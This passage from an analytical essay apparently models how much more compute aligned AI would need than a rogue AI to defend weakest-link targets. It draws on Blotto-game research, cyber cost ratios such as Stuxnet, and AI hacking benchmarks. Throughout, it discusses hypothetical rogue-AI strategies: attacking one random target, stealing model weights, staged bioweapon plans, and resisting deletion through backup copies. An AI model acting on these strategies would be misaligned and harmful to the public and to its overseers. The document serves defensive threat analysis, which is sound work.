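Defenders with less than this can still keep every target if the attacker happens to choose a defended one. With 90 units, they can secretly put 10 units on each of nine targets out of 100. A rogue side that sends its 10 units to a random target then fails 9% of the time. If it could see the defences, it would never fail. A 90 to 10 split therefore gives the aligned side at most a 9% chance of keeping all 100 targets, even though the same split lets it keep 94 of them.

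Defending is even harder when luck affects the outcome. Suppose again that each side's chance of winning at a target equals its share of the force there. Both sides now do best to spread their forces evenly across the targets, the rogue side because every attack gives it another chance to get lucky. If the aligned side has a share s of the total force, it holds each target with probability s and all n targets with probability sⁿ.

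| Targets that must all hold | Aligned share needed for certainty if the larger force always wins | Aligned share needed for a 90% chance if luck matters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 98.95% |
| 100 | 99.01% | 99.895% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.9895% |

A 90% share is not enough in any row. A 99% share is enough for ten targets under either assumption, but if luck matters, it gives only a 37% chance of holding 100 targets.

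### How much each side has at stake

These calculations assume that each side has a fixed force and uses all of it. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) instead lets each side decide how much effort to make, given what it would gain by winning. It finds that a defender with many fronts gets nothing from the contest on average, even if defending is easier than attacking on each front. Sometimes the defender surrenders without making any effort.

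Caring more about the outcome helps the defender, but a defender with many fronts to hold can still lose most of the time. Suppose there are 100 fronts, and holding them all is worth 100 times as much to the defender as a breakthrough is to the attacker. By Clark and Konrad's formula, the defender puts 100 times as much effort into each front as the attacker does, but holds all 100 only about 37% of the time.

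*The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) studies a similar contest in which the larger force always wins. The result depends on the ratio of the defender's stake to the attacker's, divided by a measure of the defender's exposure. If every target is a weakest link, the exposure equals the number of targets.

Suppose the defender's stake is 200 times the attacker's. With 100 targets, the defender's relative strength is 200/100, or 2. The attacker doesn't attack half the time, and half of its attacks succeed, so the defender loses a quarter of the time. With 1,000 targets, the defender's relative strength is only 0.2. The attacker always attacks, the defender leaves every target unguarded 80% of the time to save resources, and the attacker wins 90% of the time.

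The model has the defender leave every vital site unguarded four days out of five, which no government would do. It gives this result because both sides care only about their average gain minus the resources they use, so a defender that can't expect to gain from fighting has no reason to fight. A more believable prediction is that the attacker strikes a single target, chosen at random. Kovenock and Roberson report that people in laboratory experiments did this more than 80% of the time. Even when luck mattered and the theory predicted an attack on every target, people attacked just one almost 45% of the time and all of them less than 30%. A rogue AI might calculate better than they did, but the experiments at least suggest that concentrating on one target is a natural strategy.

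A rogue AI that expects its developer to delete it has a larger stake in a successful attack than one that doesn't. If the threat of deletion doubled its stake, the defender's relative strength would halve.

### What lowers the requirement

The most alarming figure here, that defenders need an advantage of 1,000 to 1, applies when there are 1,000 equally vital targets that each need their own fixed defence. Real defenders can often manage with a smaller advantage.

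The aligned side can reduce the share it needs by accepting some losses. If only ten of the 1,000 targets could lead to a catastrophe, it needs ten times the rogue side's force to make those ten safe. A 9 to 1 advantage isn't quite enough, but 99 to 1 is more than enough. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, considers a defender that has to place its forces first, where the attacker can see them. The defender should make the attacker's best option as poor as possible by strengthening the most attractive site until it is no more attractive than the next one, then strengthening both, and so on.

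This strategy has a drawback when the defender knows things about its sites that the attacker doesn't. In *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007), moving guards to a weak site protects it but may also reveal to the attacker that it is weak. A company that suddenly cut off one laboratory's network would run the same risk.

Defences that can move reduce the requirement further. Suppose one reserve, as strong as the rogue side's whole force, can reach any of 100 targets before an attack there succeeds. Ten such reserves can cover all 1,000 targets, so the aligned side needs a 10 to 1 advantage instead of 1,000 to 1. If a single reserve could reach every target in time, equal forces would be enough. Aligned AI could move its effort between computer networks much faster than an army moves between towns, but attacks on those networks can also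 be very fast. A reserve can't stop an attack that nobody notices, and the rogue side could draw it away with a false alarm.

Early warning has a similar effect. If intelligence narrows the likely targets from 1,000 to 50, the aligned side needs a 50 to 1 advantage. A 99% share of compute is enough for that, but a 90% share is not. The benefit depends on the intelligence being right. If 5% of attacks come somewhere else, the aligned side loses at least 5% of the time, however strong it is at the 50 sites.

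Warnings can also be hard to obtain or use. *Do Prediction Markets Aid Defenders in a Weak-Link Contest?* (Hao, Deck and Porter, 2015) reports an experiment in which some defenders could see a prediction market where traders bet on what the attacker would do. Seeing the market didn't help defenders win more often. But traders guessing at a rival's plan may know very little about it, so the result is only weak evidence against the usefulness of better sources, such as the rogue AI's own messages.

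### Protecting everything at once

The number of targets matters much less if one measure protects all of them. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) distinguishes guards, who protect only the site where they are posted, from border defence, intelligence and counterterrorist operations, which protect every site when they succeed. A patch for a widely used program belongs in the second group, because it protects every computer that installs it.

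Kovenock and Roberson's 2010 survey includes a model of such a measure. Suppose two sides compete for 100 targets, each worth 10 units to either side, and each side spends one unit for every unit of force it uses. One side can also spend 20 units on a measure that adds 5 units of force at every target, which would otherwise take 500. It uses the measure 98% of the time and expects to gain 480 units. The other side expects to gain nothing, and 48% of the time it doesn't compete at all.

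The shared measure has to work at every target. If owners patch 990 of 1,000 computers, the rogue side can still attack the other ten, and the defenders have to protect those separately or disconnect them.

Backups reduce the share the defender needs for a different reason. In Kovenock and Roberson's 2017 model, a vital service may have several interchangeable sites, and the attacker has to take them all to stop the service. A service with a single site adds 1 to the defender's exposure, but a group of k interchangeable sites adds only 1/k. The defender can guard one site in each group without revealing which, so the attacker has to send all k sites enough force to beat the guards.

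In the earlier example with 1,000 vital sites, the attacker won 90% of the time. If each service ran on ten interchangeable sites instead of one, the defender's exposure would fall from 1,000 to 100 and the attacker would win 25% of the time. The defender would own ten times as many sites without having to guard any more of them at once.

The sites in a group have to fail separately. Ten servers with the same security flaw are close to a single target, because an AI that can break into one can break into the rest with little extra effort. Backups are therefore safest when they run different software, although a single repair can then no longer fix them all. A hospital might use standard software for most of its work and keep an unrelated system, or even paper records, for emergencies.

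### Which targets are weakest links

Kovenock and Roberson give electricity grids, oil pipelines, transport and communication systems as examples of networks that may fail if they lose one component. For electricity, this seems too pessimistic as a general rule, since grid operators usually plan to maintain supply after losing any single large power station or transmission line, so an attacker would have to disable a particular combination of sites. Kovenock and Roberson (2015) model networks like this and find that the attacker strikes one randomly chosen set of sites just large enough to split the network. If the smallest such sets contained three sites, the rogue side would have to win in three places at once.

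In a struggle over resources, the aligned side can lose some servers, bank accounts and even whole data centres and still hold nearly everything, so most of what a rogue AI could attack isn't a weakest link. If the aligned side aims to keep most of the world's resources, the Blotto game is the better model. In that game, an aligned side with 99% of the force would lose only about half a percent of the targets.

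Defending against biological weapons is much closer to a true weakest-link problem. If any one of several hundred laboratories could make a virus capable of starting a pandemic, the aligned side would need to stop the rogue side from using every one of them. The aligned side could reduce the number of targets instead of increasing its share of compute. If 500 laboratories could make the virus, and governments removed the necessary equipment or materials from 450 of them, the compute advantage needed would fall from 500:1 to 50:1.

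The aligned side might not have to guard each laboratory individually either. The attacker needs only one target, but it has to complete every step of its plan, so blocking any one step would stop it. To cause a pandemic, a rogue AI would need to design the virus, obtain materials, get people or robots to do the work and release the result. If it had an independent 50% chance of getting through each of those four steps, it would succeed about 6% of the time. If every laboratory bought a necessary material from the same five suppliers, checking orders at those five could protect all 500 laboratories.

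A secret is only as safe as its least secure copy, so each backup adds to the risk of theft. A developer that keeps its model's parameters in 20 data centres is well protected against losing them, but it has to secure all 20, because a thief needs to copy the parameters from only one. Keeping them in two data centres would leave a tenth as many places to guard against theft, but a fire or an attack would be more likely to destroy every copy.

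The roles reverse when the aligned side tries to destroy every copy of a rogue AI. The aligned side must then succeed against all of them, because each copy is a backup for the others.

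## What attack and defence cost in computer security

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists nine advantages that attackers have and nine that defenders have. One of the attackers' advantages is that, as security engineers often say, an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. That alone would describe a weakest-link contest, in which an aligned side with thousands of systems to protect might need well over 99% of the compute. One of the defenders' advantages is that an attacker must get through every layer of defence.

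The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that UK AISI uses to test AI models, has 32 steps. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released only to selected organisations, completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. If the steps were independent and equally hard, that result would imply about a 96% chance of success at each one. The simulated network has no defenders. If defenders had a 10% chance of catching the model at each step, and catching it once ended the attack, its chance of finishing would fall from 30% to about 1%.

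An attacker can keep trying, but a few extra layers of defence can offset many extra attempts. If each independent layer stops 90% of attacks, one more layer cancels a tenfold increase in the number of attacks, and three more cancel a thousandfold increase. A company that added three layers would then be in no more danger than before from a rogue side that had 1,000 times as much compute. An attacker that learns from its failures would do better than this, though.

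### Who pays for security

Many organisations don't add the layers of defence they could. In 2001, the computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that security often fails because the people who could prevent an attack aren't the ones who would suffer from it. American banks had to refund disputed cash withdrawals unless they could prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain the customer usually had to prove that the bank had made a mistake. The British banks became careless and had more fraud, even though they spent more on security than the American banks. A company whose server secretly runs a rogue AI is in a similar position to the British banks, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

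Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a standard model of how much a company should spend on protection in 2002. Let v be the chance of a successful attack without extra spending, L the loss it would cause and z the amount the company spends. In a simple version of one of their formulas, spending reduces the chance of a successful attack to

v / (1 + αz)

where α measures how well the spending works. The company wants to minimise z plus its remaining expected loss, and calculus gives the best amount as

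z = (√(αvL) − 1) / α

Suppose a company has a 40% chance of losing $10 million, and α is 1 with money measured in millions of dollars. The company should spend $1 million on security, which cuts the chance to 20% and saves $2 million on average. A second million would save only another $0.67 million, so the company should stop there. Gordon and Loeb found that, for the kinds of formula they studied, a company should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on security.

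If the attack would also do $90 million of damage to other people, the best amount to spend on defence, counting everyone's losses, is about $5.3 million. That reduces the chance of a successful attack to 6%, but the company's own losses still justify spending only $1 million. An aligned side made up of such companies would spend less than a fifth of what its situation justified on defence, however large its share of the world's compute. Even $5.3 million wouldn't satisfy somebody who wanted to prevent any catastrophe, since reducing the chance to 1% would take $39 million.

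### What Stuxnet cost

To test the idea that attackers have the advantage, Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University estimated what both sides spent on Stuxnet, the program that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium centrifuges. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (Slayton, 2017), she puts the attackers' costs at hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran's at tens of millions, so the attackers spent very roughly 10 times as much as Iran.

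Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, explains that intelligence was the largest cost for the attackers who damaged Iran's centrifuges. They needed to know how Iran's engineers ran the machines, and people often keep such knowledge in their heads rather than on a computer. Slayton concludes that breaking into a network can be cheap but that precise physical damage is difficult and expensive. A rogue AI would face the same obstacle, and more compute wouldn't help it find information that nobody had recorded.

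Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months. Slayton estimates that both sides valued the programme at around $10 billion a year, so the delay might have been worth up to $2.5 billion to the attackers. The high cost of the attack relative to defence therefore didn't make it irrational, and a similar cost wouldn't necessarily deter a rogue AI that cared enough about the result.

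Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objected that Stuxnet is probably an outlier because its target was a hardened site with no connection to outside networks. Slayton replied that influential cases are worth studying even if they aren't typical. Her reply justifies studying Stuxnet, but it doesn't justify applying her ratio to an ordinary company whose computers are all online.

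### Ratios from earlier attacks

Other estimates point the opposite way. *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace* (Malone, 2012) calculated how much defenders spent for each dollar attackers spent. The next table adds Slayton's estimate and the share of compute each ratio would imply if it also applied to a conflict between AI systems.

| Case | Attackers' spending to defenders' | Implied aligned share |
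|---|---|---|
| Malone: one low-budget attacker and one low-budget defender | 1 to 1.32 | 57% |
| Malone: Stuxnet | 1 to 7 | 88% |
| Malone: all attackers and all American businesses | 1 to 131 | 99.2% |
| Malone: attacks on Estonia, 2007 | 1 to 424 | 99.8% |
| Slayton: Stuxnet | About 10 to 1 | 9% |

The two estimates for Stuxnet differ by a factor of about 70. Malone had no figures for Iran's spending on computer security, so he worked partly from American nuclear budgets and the relative size of the two economies. Even the cost of creating Stuxnet is uncertain, with estimates from $20 million to $1 billion in a discussion on a security blog, Cluley's *Stuxnet*.

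The ratio of defence spending to attack spending for Estonia depends on what counts as defence. Malone estimated that attackers spent about $72,000 renting hijacked computers to flood Estonian websites with traffic for a month. For the defenders, he added up the estimated yearly security budgets of the government, three news organisations and two banks, which came to about $30.5 million. If we count only one month of those budgets, the ratio falls from 424 to about 35. For American businesses, his method implied $1.7 trillion of security spending, which he admitted seemed high.

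The main problem with these ratios, which better accounting wouldn't solve, is that they record what defenders spent rather than what they needed to spend. Estonia's websites went down despite the 424 to 1 ratio, and $100,000 spent on different protection might have kept them running. Valeriano thinks researchers can gather good data because so many break-ins become public. Slayton replies that many others don't, and that successful intruders rarely reveal how many attempts failed first. When she asked an organiser of a US National Security Agency exercise how many attempts a break-in took, he said they didn't collect that information.

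### When both sides search harder

There may be no fixed ratio between the resources needed for attack and for defence. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later. Their main example from computer security is the search for zero-days, software flaws that the defender doesn't yet know about.

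Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker searches hard enough to find A of them, the defender finds D, and their discoveries are independent. The defender has missed a fraction (N − D)/N of the flaws, so the attacker can expect to have

A × (N − D) / N

flaws that it can use. With ten flaws in total, an attacker and a defender who each find one leave the attacker with 0.9 usable flaws on average. If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5. If each finds all ten, it has none.

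When attackers and defenders put little effort into finding software flaws, they rarely find the same ones. The security researcher Eric Rescorla therefore argued that searching for flaws does defenders little good. If a program has a million flaws, a defender who finds 10,000 has only a 1% chance of having found the one flaw that an attacker knows about. Garfinkel and Dafoe agree that this holds when both sides find few flaws, but they argue that a defender who keeps searching eventually finds them all. They see the same pattern in land invasions, where a wall along half of a border is much less than half as useful as a complete one.

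The formula assumes that finding another flaw never gets harder until none are left. A random search would find some flaws more than once, so the last ones would take much more effort to find. The table compares these two assumptions for a program with 1,000 flaws, where one unit of effort finds about one flaw at the start. It gives the ratio of defensive to attacking effort that leaves the attacker with an average of 0.1 usable flaws.

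| Attacker's effort | Ratio needed, steady search | Ratio needed, random search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 to 1 | 2,300 to 1 |
| 10 | 99 to 1 | 460 to 1 |
| 100 | 10 to 1 | 69 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 |

The required ratio falls as the attacker searches harder, because the defender has to find almost every flaw whatever the attacker does. With a random search, a 99 to 1 advantage fails against an attacker that uses 10 units of effort and succeeds against one that uses 100. A 9 to 1 advantage is enough only when both sides have so much compute that the aligned side can search the program almost completely. So a rapid increase in the world's compute might help the aligned side even if its share stayed the same.

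The result depends on two further assumptions. Garfinkel and Dafoe suppose that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but developers keep adding them as they change their software, so defenders have to find flaws faster than developers create them. They also treat the two sides' discoveries as independent. If both sides used similar AI models and tended to find the same flaws, the defender would do better. In the extreme case where both sides found the same flaws in the same order, an aligned side that searched slightly harder than the rogue side would find every flaw first.

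Some defenders may never reach the favourable end of the table. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the argument to "trailing-edge" organisations, which are slow to adopt new defences. For example, a water company with 20-year-old software might face attackers with the latest AI when it has barely started looking for flaws in that software.

### What AI attacks and defences have cost

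Since 2025, there have been direct measurements of how well AI finds software flaws and how much this costs. In August 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' automated systems looked for 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws but repaired only 43 of those. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. The average cost was about $152 per task, which a small charity could afford.

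Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in 2026 so that selected defenders could use it first. Epoch AI describes this as an initiative of more than $100 million. According to Crosley, Anthropic says participants found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. At $100 million for 10,000 flaws, each would have cost $10,000 to find, but participants may have spent much less.

For attacks, the most detailed results come from The Last Ones, a test attack with multiple steps that UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each AI attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and by late July four publicly released closed models had completed it at least once. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that the open model Kimi K3 completed it in 1 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on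 average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models.

Larger token budgets help, at least for the best models. UK AISI used to find that extra tokens rarely changed a result, because models got stuck. Since November 2025, it has found that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. In its network tests, the strongest models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Weaker models still get stuck, and Crosley notes that the open model GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11. More tokens therefore can't fully make up for using a weaker model.

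An attempt costs less than early reports suggested. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) estimated the cost at $12,500 for Mythos Preview, but Crosley points out that this figure prices every token as output, although input is much cheaper. UK AISI later reported that runs of the same length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though none of those models finished. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley) reports that the best run with Opus 4.6 completed 22 steps in around ten hours.

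Mythos Preview's price per token was five times that of Opus 4.6, so an attempt might have cost about $425. Each completed attack would then cost roughly $1,400 at a 30% success rate, or about $700 at 60%. A human expert charging $100 an hour would cost $2,000. The AI's price advantage is modest, but a side with enough hardware can run thousands of copies, and few attackers could hire thousands of experts.

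At $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, the $425 cost of one attempt would buy about 210 hours on a single chip. A rogue side with 160,000 of these chips, or 1% of the compute running at the end of 2025, could make about 18,000 attempts a day. With eight chips, it could make about one a day, if the model fits on them. Against networks as weak as the simulated one, even a rogue side with only a few chips would have enough compute to be dangerous.

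Cheap attempts also make attacks worthwhile at lower success rates. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) expect criminals to attack thousands of small targets that weren't previously worth an expert's time. If a successful attack is worth $10,000, an attacker who pays $2,000 per attempt has to succeed at least 20% of the time to break even. At $85 per attempt, a success rate of 0.85% is enough. A rogue AI might not care about profit, but it would still have to choose between attacking and using its chips for something else.

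All these figures for The Last Ones overstate what the same money would buy against a defended network. The intruder starts inside the network, there are no active defenders, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. Crosley quotes UK AISI as saying it can't tell how the results would carry over to defended systems.

*Deception and Detection*, an article in the journal *International Security*, argues that AI automation is more useful to defenders than to attackers, because attackers depend on creative deception. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, the article predicts short-term opportunities for attackers but a long-term advantage for defenders. The simulated network can't test this argument because it has no defenders to deceive.

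UK AISI has also used AI as a defender would, to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own research platform. One AI model found a chain of five weaknesses for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. Deciding which of the AI's many reports mattered was harder, and took the judgement of the most experienced engineers. A basic alarm system missed all of the AI's activity, while a more advanced one detected some of it.

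### Whether the bigger spender wins

Breunig concludes from UK AISI's results that if AI keeps finding flaws for as long as someone pays for tokens, defenders "need to spend more tokens discovering exploits than attackers will spend exploiting them". He compares this to cryptocurrency mining, where miners compete by doing more calculations than their rivals. Lower token prices don't change the argument, because they reduce both sides' costs.

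Under this rule, the aligned side needs only slightly more compute than the rogue side to protect a single program. To protect 100 vital programs, it needs about 100 times as much compute as the rogue side, as in the weakest-link contests described earlier.

Sharing code reduces the number of programs to defend. If 1,000 companies use the same open-source library and each spends $100 searching it for flaws, an attacker has to spend more than $100,000 to beat them. If each company writes its own version instead, an attacker has to spend just over $100 to beat any one of them. Breunig acknowledges that a widely used library is also a more valuable target, so attackers will spend more on it.

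His rule is probably too optimistic about how much it helps to use more tokens than the attacker. In the random search described earlier, if a program has 1,000 flaws and the aligned side makes 90 units of effort to the attacker's 10, the attacker still ends up with about nine usable flaws, and the aligned side loses the program. But the rule is too pessimistic if defenders can use their tokens more efficiently than attackers, and there are good reasons to think they can.

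Slayton points out that defenders have complete access to their own systems. An attacker may see only the parts exposed to the outside. If access to the source code made each unit of defensive compute five times as productive, the aligned side would need 20 times the rogue side's compute, instead of 100 times, to protect 100 programs. This advantage disappears for open-source software, which anyone can read, and for any program whose code the rogue AI has stolen.

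| Assumption | Defensive compute for each unit of attacking compute | Aligned share needed |
|---|---|---|
| The bigger spender wins, one program | Just over 1 | Just over 50% |
| The bigger spender wins, 100 programs | 100 | 99% |
| The same, but source code makes defence five times as productive | 20 | 95% |
| Random search for 1,000 flaws, attacker's effort of 100 | 69 | 98.6% |
| Random search for 1,000 flaws, attacker's effort of 1,000 | 9 | 90% |

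Defenders may also get the best models first. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Suppose defenders start searching five months before attackers, and both spend the same amount each month. The defenders will have done six times as much searching as the attackers after the attackers' first month, but only twice as much after their fifth. A head start therefore helps most at the beginning, and it helps much less if the rogue AI is a copy of the newest model.

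Defenders who find a flaw first protect only the users who install the patch. Publishing a patch can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Crosley describes a case that Anthropic reported in September 2026, in which a researcher gave an open model the public details of a patch for Chrome. The model produced a working attack on unpatched browsers after eight hours of work, at a cost of $20.40. If defenders had spent $10,000 to find such a flaw, the attacker would have spent about a five-hundredth as much to exploit it.

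Suppose that half of all owners install a patch for a software flaw within 30 days of its release, and that half of the remaining owners install it in each 30-day period after that. Eight hours after the release, more than 99% of the affected computers would still have the flaw. Even if the aligned side had 99.99% of the world's compute, using all of it to search for more flaws would not protect any of those computers sooner.

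Owners often have a good reason to delay updates. A hospital that installs a faulty update may lose the use of its scanners. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* lists the need for reliability as a disadvantage of defence. Aligned AI could shorten the delay by testing each update on a simulated copy of the hospital's network, but hospital staff would still have to agree to restart the machines.
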